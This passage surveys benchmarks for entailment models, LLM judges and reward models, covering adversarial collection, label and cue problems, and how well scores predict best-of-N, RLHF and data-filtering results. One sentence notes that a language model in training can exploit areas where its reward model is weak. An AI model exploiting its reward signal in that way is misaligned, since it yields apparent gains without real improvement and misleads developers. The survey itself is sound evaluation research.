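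The problem gets worse as scores approach 100%. If the best judge scores 93.3% on 350 items, a rival would need nearly 97%, or about half as many errors, for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the two judges item by item would detect smaller differences, because both answer the same questions. Even so, JudgeBench could no longer be able to rank the best judges while they still make errors that matter.

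The three highest-scoring single judges on RewardBench in Su and colleagues' comparison, all small, have almost the same scores on that benchmark but still differ on the newer tests. The RewardBench scores cover safety, mathematics and code, the RewardBench 2 scores cover safety and mathematics, and the JudgeBench scores cover mathematics and code.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
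|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge | 92.4% | 68.5% | 63.8% |
| RM-OPD, based on DeepSeek | 91.6% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| RM-OPD, based on Qwen | 91.5% | 69.1% | 69.3% |

The three systems are within one point of each other on RewardBench, but 6 points apart on RewardBench 2 and 9 on JudgeBench. RISE-Judge is first on RewardBench and last on the other two. The JudgeBench gap is less certain because it is based on so few items.

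Comparing scores from different benchmarks also requires adjusting for guessing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges and argues that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad because it includes lucky guesses. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 73.1% on RewardBench 2, but guessing earns 50% on the first and 25% on most of the second. If the model knew the answer to 86.2% of the items and guessed the rest, it would score 93.1% with two options and 89.7% with four. The extra options therefore account for only about 3 of the 20 points it lost, and the rest must come from harder items or from cues that no longer helped.

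## How exhausted benchmarks were replaced

To replace a saturated benchmark, researchers need to find items that current systems get wrong without introducing bad labels or new cues. Around 2020, entailment researchers looked for such items mainly by asking people to fool a model. Developers of judge benchmarks have relied more on new prompts and questions with checkable answers, but they have also used models to write, choose and label items.

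### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams et al., 2019) introduced ANLI, which kept the three entailment labels but paid workers a bonus for finding a model's mistakes. Building a test from examples that a current model gets wrong is called *adversarial collection*.

A worker sees a short passage and a target label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis to fit. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gave each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker suggests why, and two other workers check the label, with a third to break a tie. After each round, the researchers train a stronger model on the new data and start again with new passages.

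One passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker trying to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled it an entailment. Two of the three checkers agreed with the worker that it was a contradiction, and the third chose neutral.

The test sets contain only hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check. The last three rows of this table give the accuracy of models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds of ANLI. Guessing would score 33%.

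| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that workers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
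| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The same RoBERTa model scored 92.6% on SNLI and about 91% on MultiNLI, so ANLI gave developers much more room to improve. Workers also found the later models harder to fool, needing an average of 3.4 attempts in the first round and 6.4 in the other two.

ANLI followed Geva and colleagues' advice and reserved some workers for the test set. The three models scored 3 to 5 points lower on these workers' examples than on the whole test set, a difference the paper called negligible. The drop is much smaller than the one on OpenBookQA, but it suggests that some annotator effect remained.

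A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI, so the old cues no longer worked. That makes sense, because a hypothesis containing a familiar cue would rarely fool a model that had learned it. But a hypothesis-only classifier that also trained on ANLI scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds, so the new workers had left new cues, though weaker ones than in SNLI.

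### Dynabench

If models master one round of ANLI, researchers can collect another. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a web platform for entailment, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. People try to fool current models, other people check the examples, and developers use the results to test and train the next models. The platform also measures progress differently, by how often people fool a model.

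The method changed with the task. For sentiment analysis, workers produced more varied examples when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they invented one. For hate speech, the researchers trained analysts instead of hiring online workers. In the last three of four rounds, the analysts made small edits to about half of the entries to reverse the label. The original and edited entries share most of their words, so simple cues are less useful for predicting the label. *Dynatask* (2022) later provided software for other researchers to set up their own tasks on the platform.

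### The case against building tests from a model's errors

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accepted that the old benchmarks had failed but rejected this remedy. They proposed four criteria for a sound benchmark:

- **Validity.** A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items must therefore cover the full range of skills involved, without artifacts that let a system reach near-human scores in some other way.
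- **Reliable labels.** The makers should remove careless errors and unclear cases, and have some way of handling legitimate disagreement.
- **Statistical power.** The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more items to detect.
- **Disincentives for bias.** The benchmark should favour a system without harmful social biases over an otherwise equal system that has them.

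They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Building a test from examples that a model gets wrong makes it harder, but they argued that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test and can reward systems for being different without being better.

Suppose a pool has 100 sound items and the model used to build the test, the *adversary*, gets 20 of them wrong. Only those 20 go into the test. Model B also gets 20 items wrong, but none of the same ones. Both models score 80% on the pool, but on the test B scores 100% and the adversary scores zero. Model C makes 15 of the adversary's 20 errors and no others. It scores 85% on the pool, the best of the three, but only 25% on the test, far below B.

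The test also leaves out whatever the adversary already does well, so a later model could lose one of those skills without scoring lower.

Bowman and Dahl preferred to build ordinary tests more carefully. Experts could add items to fill gaps, and organisers could pay workers extra for avoiding overused words. The main obstacle is cost, since even on optimistic assumptions a set of 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They did see a place for adversarial competitions that treat every system the same way. In these, people try to fool several systems, and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool.

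### Evidence that the adversary is at a disadvantage

ANLI's first scores fit this criticism. BERT trailed RoBERTa by 16.4 points in round 1, where workers had targeted BERT, and by less than a point in rounds 2 and 3, where they had targeted RoBERTa. Gaps shrink when every model scores close to random guessing, but that would not change the models' order. XLNet, which no round targeted, trailed RoBERTa by 6.2 points in round 1, then led it by 1.8 in round 2 and 3.9 in round 3. The 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance.

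In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the problem on a larger scale. They used AFLite, an algorithm that selects hard items from an existing dataset. AFLite represents each item by the numbers that a model, called the adversary, computes for it. It then repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and deletes the items that most of them label correctly. They filtered four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, with each of 18 adversaries.

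Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary. Their scores on that set were so close that a few items could change the ranking, which also varied with the choice of adversary. No model rose in the ranking on the set that its own base model had filtered, and almost all dropped several places, except the weakest, which already ranked too low to fall.

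Filtering SNLI and MultiNLI with stronger adversaries also left a higher share of items on which annotators had disagreed. A filtered test can therefore be harder partly because more of its labels are doubtful.

### How Dynabench's makers replied

Kiela and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. Using several kinds of model as adversaries makes a test less dependent on one model's weaknesses, and Dynabench's fourth entailment round used two. Developers can also test models on every earlier round and on good ordinary benchmarks, which would reveal any skills the models had lost. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, but could be worth the extra money if it stayed useful longer. ANLI did stay useful, since Madaan and colleagues found that models still had plenty of room to improve on it in 2024.

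A changing benchmark makes old and new scores hard to compare. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a service that runs the models itself. Developers upload a model once, and the service can test it again when new data arrive.

The evidence against filtering is also stronger than the evidence against ANLI's method. Phang and colleagues could examine only two of ANLI's adversaries, and they did not conclude that adversarial tests are unusable. AFLite does not check the labels of the items it filters, whereas people checked ANLI's test labels. In samples of 500 items per round, an expert considered only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. As for missing skills, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) classified all of ANLI's development items by the kind of inference they require, so developers can at least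 see which skills the test covers.

Phang and colleagues expected multiple adversaries to reduce the penalty for any one model but not the surplus of contested items. Adding rounds does not correct the ranking of models B and C either, unless the test also includes items that the adversaries got right.

### RewardBench 2: new prompts and four responses

Developers also train on some of RewardBench's source datasets. *JudgeBench* gives this as a likely reason the best reward models scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code.

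Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70% of the prompts for RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations in WildChat, which collects real chats between consenting users and language models. They compared the prompts with twenty common evaluations and found no overlap. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses.

| Domain | Prompts | Rejected responses | Basis for the labels |
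|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors, some of them deliberate | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a stated constraint | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach a wrong answer | Models voted on the answer, then researchers checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request that a model should decline | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked every item |
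| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly altered prompt | Researchers checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Give a wrong answer to a question with several right ones | Researchers wrote and checked items with help from AI |

On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B showed that the extra options explain only a small part of such a drop.

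The responses come from 20 models, partly because reward models can favour answers from related models. Malik and colleagues had eight models answer 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from the language model they were built on, or a closely related one, somewhat higher than other reward models did. Using a varied pool spreads this advantage more widely but does not remove it.

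Two choices probably made the test easier. Reward models spotted deliberate factual errors more easily than natural ones, but more than half of the factual items include deliberate errors because natural ones alone would have produced too few items. In Safety, each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a judge that always preferred refusals could do very well without reading the prompt. RewardBench had included harmless requests with alarming words to detect such judges, so its successor is weaker in this respect.

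### JudgeBench: pairs from questions with known answers

*JudgeBench* starts with difficult exam questions, puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems that already have an answer and an automatic way to check it. GPT-4o answers each question several times. If its answers are all right or all wrong, the researchers drop the question. Otherwise, they pair a right answer with a wrong one.

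Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which removes the writer's style as a cue, and the label does not depend on anyone's preferences. The automatic checker sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, which could have made layout a cue. The researchers therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the answers too, and discarded any on which the two disagreed. This left 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

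LLM judges see each pair in both orders and get no credit if they contradict themselves. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, well above the 25% expected from a judge that guessed separately each time, though the paper compares the score to random guessing. With a more detailed prompt it scored 56.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model each reached 64.3%, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, reached 80.9%.

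The pairs come from questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which could put the model at a disadvantage similar to that of ANLI's adversaries. To check, the researchers built a second set of 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

The researchers suggest that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, wrote pairs that were harder for every judge. That may explain GPT-4o's drop of 2.7 points but not Claude's drop of 19.5. Each judge outscored the other on the pairs the other had written, so the choice of writer determined which judge looked better.

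The benchmark may also measure problem-solving more than judging. When GPT-4o and Claude answered the questions themselves, they scored 54.6% and 64.6%, almost the same as their accuracy as judges. The exception was coding, where Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a judge cannot score well from the responses alone. Models write four answers to a question in clearly different styles, and a model then writes a new prompt to suit each answer. In an item about armed robbery, a short, formal answer is right for a prompt requesting a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is right for a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Every answer is right under one prompt and wrong under the other three, so a judge that ignores the prompt scores exactly 25%. Gururangan and colleagues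 had recommended this kind of balance for entailment data.

The best of 24 reward-model configurations picked the right answer 49.3% of the time. Some of the errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark, because models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking. Two models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and people inspected only a 20% sample. One of the reviewers, DeepSeek-V3.2, is also a judge that the benchmark tests.

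*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,205 human-labeled response pairs in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator chose a response or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. These explanations allow a check that a verdict alone does not. AI judges often gave explanations that supported their own verdicts even when people had preferred the other response, so a coherent explanation is not evidence of a correct verdict.

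Allowing ties avoids forcing a choice between equal answers, but it makes accuracy harder to interpret. Annotators chose a tie on 94.6% of safety judgments. Across all criteria, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for always choosing the most common label. Its lead was much larger (49.4 to 28.3) on a measure that gives every label equal weight.

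Annotators also still seem to interpret the same criterion differently, which is an old problem. They judged 2.5% of pairs to be ties on naturalness in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The responses differed between languages, but the size of the gap suggests that the annotators also understood naturalness differently. The data cannot separate these explanations because they include only one choice per pair and criterion.

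*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced general preference with explicit legal standards. Legal annotators wrote grading criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. Fixed rules or a commercial language model then scored responses from about 30 models, and the researchers paired responses whose scores differed clearly. A person checked each pair, and the researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs where that person agreed with the automatic preference.

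Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest both without the reference answer (86.9%) and with it (91.8%). In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, agreement was only around 80%, so the best judges may have less room to improve than their scores suggest. The pairs also contain familiar cues, since strong commercial models wrote a larger share of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones. Chosen responses are a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long on questions about legal decisions.

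### Selecting items by error or by agreement

| Benchmark | Earlier fault it reduces | Fault that remains | Problem it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Old hypothesis cues, shared annotators | Weaker cues in new hypotheses | Disadvantage for the adversary |
| Dynabench | A fixed test that wears out | Artificial writing | Scores that are hard to compare over time |
| RewardBench 2 | Reused prompts, only one right answer | A refusal cue in Safety | Factual labels that depend on two models |
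| JudgeBench | Style cues, disputed labels | Few items | Disadvantage for the model that wrote the pairs |
| RMGAP | Answers that judges can guess without the prompt | One official answer per prompt | Prompts and checks mostly by models |
| PRIMEAPE | Labels proposed by models, forced choices | Possible annotator effects | Accuracy dominated by ties |
| LegalRewardBench | Vague standards of quality | Length and source-model cues | Loss of pairs on which the scorer and the checker disagree |

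ANLI kept items that a model got wrong. LegalRewardBench and the factual part of RewardBench 2 did nearly the opposite, removing items on which a model disagreed with the proposed label. This filtering produces cleaner labels but can favour the model that did the checking.

Suppose people label 100 pairs correctly and the checking model gets 15 of them wrong. If the researchers drop those 15, the checking model scores 100% on the remaining 85. A better judge gets five of the dropped pairs and two of the remaining pairs wrong. It outscores the checking model by 93% to 85% on the original set, but ranks below it on the remaining pairs, with 97.6%.

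In practice the advantage may be smaller, because a model's verdict can change with its instructions. RewardBench 2 kept a factual item only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with its label. But when Malik and colleagues later tested the model as an ordinary judge, it scored 73.3% on those items.

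## Whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

Developers use judges to pick the best of several answers, to train language models and to filter data. They usually choose a judge by its benchmark score, assuming that a higher score means better results in the intended use. *Downstream validity* is the degree to which that assumption holds.

A benchmark can have low downstream validity even if its items have no faults. Suppose a test of mathematical solutions has correct labels and no layout cues, and judges' scores on it range from 55% to 80%. It may accurately rank judges' ability to find errors in algebra and still be a poor guide to which one should grade replies to customer complaints. To find out, someone has to try several judges on the intended task and compare the results with their benchmark scores. Entailment researchers made this kind of comparison in 2019, on a task that was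 already a form of judging.

### Entailment models as judges of summaries

The source of a faithful summary should entail every sentence in it, so an entailment model can in principle check summaries. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) tested this on news articles. Online workers found errors in 8% to 26% of the summaries written by three systems of the time. One system confused a mother with her son and wrote that Prince George was about to give birth.

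The researchers had a summariser propose several summaries of an article and used an entailment model to choose one. The score of a summary S with n sentences was

score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d of P(d entails sⱼ)

The formula scores each summary sentence sⱼ against the source sentence d that supports it best, then averages these scores over the summary. Choosing the summary with the highest average is essentially best-of-N selection with an entailment model as the judge.

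The table compares five models' benchmark accuracy with two measures of error. The summary test used 107 articles, each with five candidate summaries, including at least one correct and one incorrect. The sentence test used 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence.

| Model | Accuracy on its entailment benchmark | Incorrect summary chosen | Incorrect sentence preferred |
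|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MultiNLI) | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 73.7% (MultiNLI) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT | 83.6% (MultiNLI) | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Summariser's own first choice | | 42.1% | |
| Random choice | | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| People | | | 16.1% |

Decomposable attention labelled 86.4% of SNLI pairs correctly but chose summaries no better than chance. BERT was right on 83.6% of MultiNLI items, which have three possible labels, but on only 64.1% of the sentence pairs, where guessing gives 50%. All five models gave at least 96% probability to the claim that a former prime minister's home "was built for inspection", because nearly all its words came from the source. HANS had already shown the same reliance on shared words.

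Falke and colleagues concluded that entailment scores do not transfer directly to this task. The table supports that conclusion more for the models' accuracy than for their ranking, since the benchmarks gave some indication of which model to choose but almost none of whether any of them was good enough. Among models tested on the same benchmark, the one with the higher score always did better on the sentence pairs. On whole summaries, the only exception was InferSent, which beat the shortcut-stacked encoder by eight articles out of 107, a difference that could be due to chance.

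In a final test, ESIM chose among 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. That increase is too small to prove harm, but there was no sign of improvement.

### How entailment models became useful checkers

One suspected cause was length, since entailment benchmarks mostly pair single sentences, while a news article can have fifty. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a model trained on MultiNLI ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but failed at ranking whole summaries, and that results improved as the premises in the training data got longer.

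*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach and shortened the input. Its simpler method splits the document and summary into sentences, finds each summary sentence's highest entailment score against any document sentence, and averages those scores, as the 2019 study did. In one example, the highest scores for three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. When the same model read the whole document and summary at once, it gave a 91% probability of entailment and missed the unsupported third sentence. A second method replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the scores of all the document sentences.

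The trained version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six collections of labelled summaries, five points above the best method that did not use entailment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50%. Results on the individual collections ranged from 62.7% to 89.5%.

Laban and colleagues attribute earlier failures to the mismatch in length, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 study had already compared sentence with sentence. In their own results, the model and training data also seem to matter. With the simpler method, replacing decomposable attention with BERT raised balanced accuracy from 56.9% to 66.6%, although both models were trained on SNLI. Splitting the text raised the score of a model trained on MultiNLI from 56.4% to 70.3%, but a model also trained on VitaminC,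 a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

A harder benchmark did not necessarily supply better training data. A large BERT model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI scored 69.9%, slightly below the 70.9% of one trained on MultiNLI alone. ANLI did prove useful with a much larger model, an 11-billion-parameter T5, which *TrueTeacher* (2023) lists among the best performers on TRUE, a wider collection of tests for factual consistency. *TRUE* (2022) found that entailment models and question-answering methods beat other approaches, and that combining the two worked especially well. A question-answering method generates questions about a summary and checks whether the summary and its source give the same answers. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) had already reported that such a method beat the entailment models on the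 373 sentence pairs.

Researchers soon used general-purpose language models for this work too. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT did better on the 2019 ranking test than both earlier methods and the human participants. ChatGPT sometimes missed an error in a summary shown alone but found it when a consistent summary was shown beside it. By 2025, RewardBench 2 used two language models to label factual errors. Its task had no source document to check against, so this choice doesn't show that entailment models had become worse at checking summaries. How a specialised checker would compare with the best language models of 2026 remains open.

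### Equal accuracy, different choices

The same question applies to reward models, and best-of-N sampling is the simplest use to test it on. There, the reward model only has to rank the best response first, whereas pairwise accuracy counts mistakes anywhere in the ranking. Suppose four responses to a prompt differ in true quality and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
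|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

Four responses make six pairs, and models A and B each get one pair wrong, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Model A prefers response 4 to response 3 but still selects response 1, which is worth 0.9. Model B prefers response 2 to response 1, so it selects response 2, which is worth 0.7. A random choice would be worth 0.6 on average, so model A gains 0.3 and model B gains only 0.1. If the same pattern held on every prompt, pairwise accuracy would not show this difference.

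RewardBench 2's format comes closer to this use, because on most items a reward model must rank one chosen response above three rejected ones. Model A would get full credit and model B none. But the format doesn't distinguish between picking the second-best response and picking the worst.

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. Average benchmark scores correlated strongly with average results (0.87), but the reward models ranged widely in quality, so the correlation among the few best could be much lower. Scores on the factuality items predicted results best, and scores on the mathematics items were especially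 good predictors of mathematics and coding results.

An experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found that the match between test and use matters. People's true preferences are hard to measure, so the researchers trained ten reward models on data in which they had randomly reversed different shares of the labels, and let each model in turn stand in for the truth. They measured how much of the possible improvement another reward model achieved:

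share achieved = (result with the tested model − starting level) / (result with the true model − starting level)

If selection by the true model raises average quality from 2 to 6 and selection by the tested model raises it to 5, the tested model achieves a 3/4 share of the true model's gain. Across the 90 combinations, accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N. For mathematics prompts, the rank correlation with the results was 0.61 for accuracy on mathematics items, but only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of item. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results. Random label errors are also simpler than the systematic biases of real reward models, so accuracy may predict less well in practice.

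### Judges that know which prompts are easy

Developers often validate an LLM judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026) shows how this can mislead in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. For example, the responses to an easy question might all deserve about 0.9, and the responses to a hard one about 0.2. A judge that gave every response to the first question 0.9 and every response to the second 0.2 would correlate almost perfectly with the reference scores, but it would be useless for choosing among responses to either question.

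Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall, but 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Picking the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have made. Model B in the example achieves 33% by the same measure. The reference scores came with the released data, not from new human votes, so errors in them may account for part of the shortfall.

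Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of comparisons between responses to the same prompt were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both shares include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates. Still, the same model judged pairs much better when it compared them directly, so a benchmark score from one procedure may not apply to the other.

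### Training with nine reward models and collecting 12,190 votes

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people whether the result is better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did this with nine reward models, most of them popular and high-scoring on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the chosen response, and one drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected response. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's data, so the nine copies differed only in which reward model had ranked the responses.

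Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing these copies with one another and with three unaltered models. The table gives the resulting Arena scores, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. It also shows how often each reward model preferred a correct response to an incorrect one on PPE's questions with checkable answers.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on checkable questions | Arena score of the trained model |
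|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *No further training* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve Llama. These four include Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RM-Bench, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron. Even the largest gain, from Athene-RM-70B, was modest. Its lead of 38 points over the untrained model corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons on the usual Arena scale. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models with lower Arena scores. Since nearly all of the reward models had good RewardBench scores, this mainly shows that small differences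 among high scores did not help in choosing a reward model.

The figures in the table have a correlation of about 0.60, but much of that comes from one reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.33.

The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's other part, 16,038 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena visitors. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and the results of training. Because the study used only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures before choosing the best one. The close match between test and use helped too, because most of the training prompts, the test pairs and the final votes came from the same website.

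The lowest score across several kinds of prompt predicted the result better than the average did. The researchers suggest a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

In the PPE experiment, each reward model ranked a fixed set of responses once. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses throughout training, and the reward model scores them. Accuracy was a weaker predictor in this setting. When Wen and colleagues replaced best-of-N with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation between accuracy and the share of the possible improvement achieved fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

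Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one reason. Training depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly. The initial push towards A is proportional to

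p(A) × p(B) × (score of A − score of B)

which is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the second. The second push is 80 times as strong.

For more than two answers, the researchers use the *reward variance*, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, weighted by how likely the language model is to write each response. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so this minimum time doubles if the variance is one-eighth as large. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance, so they put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it gives likely responses nearly the same score, even if it separates unlikely ones widely.

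To test the theory, the researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as correct and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with different reward models. One, built for the test, ranked every response correctly but kept the scores close together, with a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked the language model's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did.

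After one pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the specially built reward model, so it is not evidence that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more with longer training, because a language model trained with an inaccurate reward model can stop improving or get worse.

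Variance also depends on the language model, since each one tends to write different responses. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model changed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for all of them. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance, and the scores it gave rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate to produce the most real improvement.

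*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the criticism of accuracy by arguing that different errors affect training differently. Pairwise accuracy counts every departure from the true ranking as harmful.

### A plateau and a mismatch in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. The reward models that scored lowest on RewardBench 2 gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about the level of the DPO version. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden differences in how stable the training was.

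Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this plateau. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the model in training was a Tulu model. The two share a base model and differ only in post-training, so even a fairly small difference in lineage mattered. Results were also worse when a reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Low reward variance on an unfamiliar model's responses could partly explain this, but the experiment did not isolate a cause.

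Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of downloading that reward model. For developers who follow that advice, a benchmark is more useful for comparing training methods than for choosing a finished reward model.

### Filtering data across prompts

Developers also use reward models to decide which responses to keep as training data. This requires comparing responses to different prompts, which pairwise benchmarks never require. If two responses to one prompt score 5 and 4, and two responses to another score 3 and 2, a developer who keeps the top two will keep both responses to the first prompt. If the reward model had scored every response to the second prompt four points higher, at 7 and 6, the developer would have kept those instead. This change would not affect pairwise accuracy or any best-of-N choice.

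Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the consequences using human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They trained otherwise identical reward models with and without information about the average rating of each prompt's responses. Each model then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the model trained without the averages had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average (interval 0.07 to 0.16). The result was similar at the smaller size.

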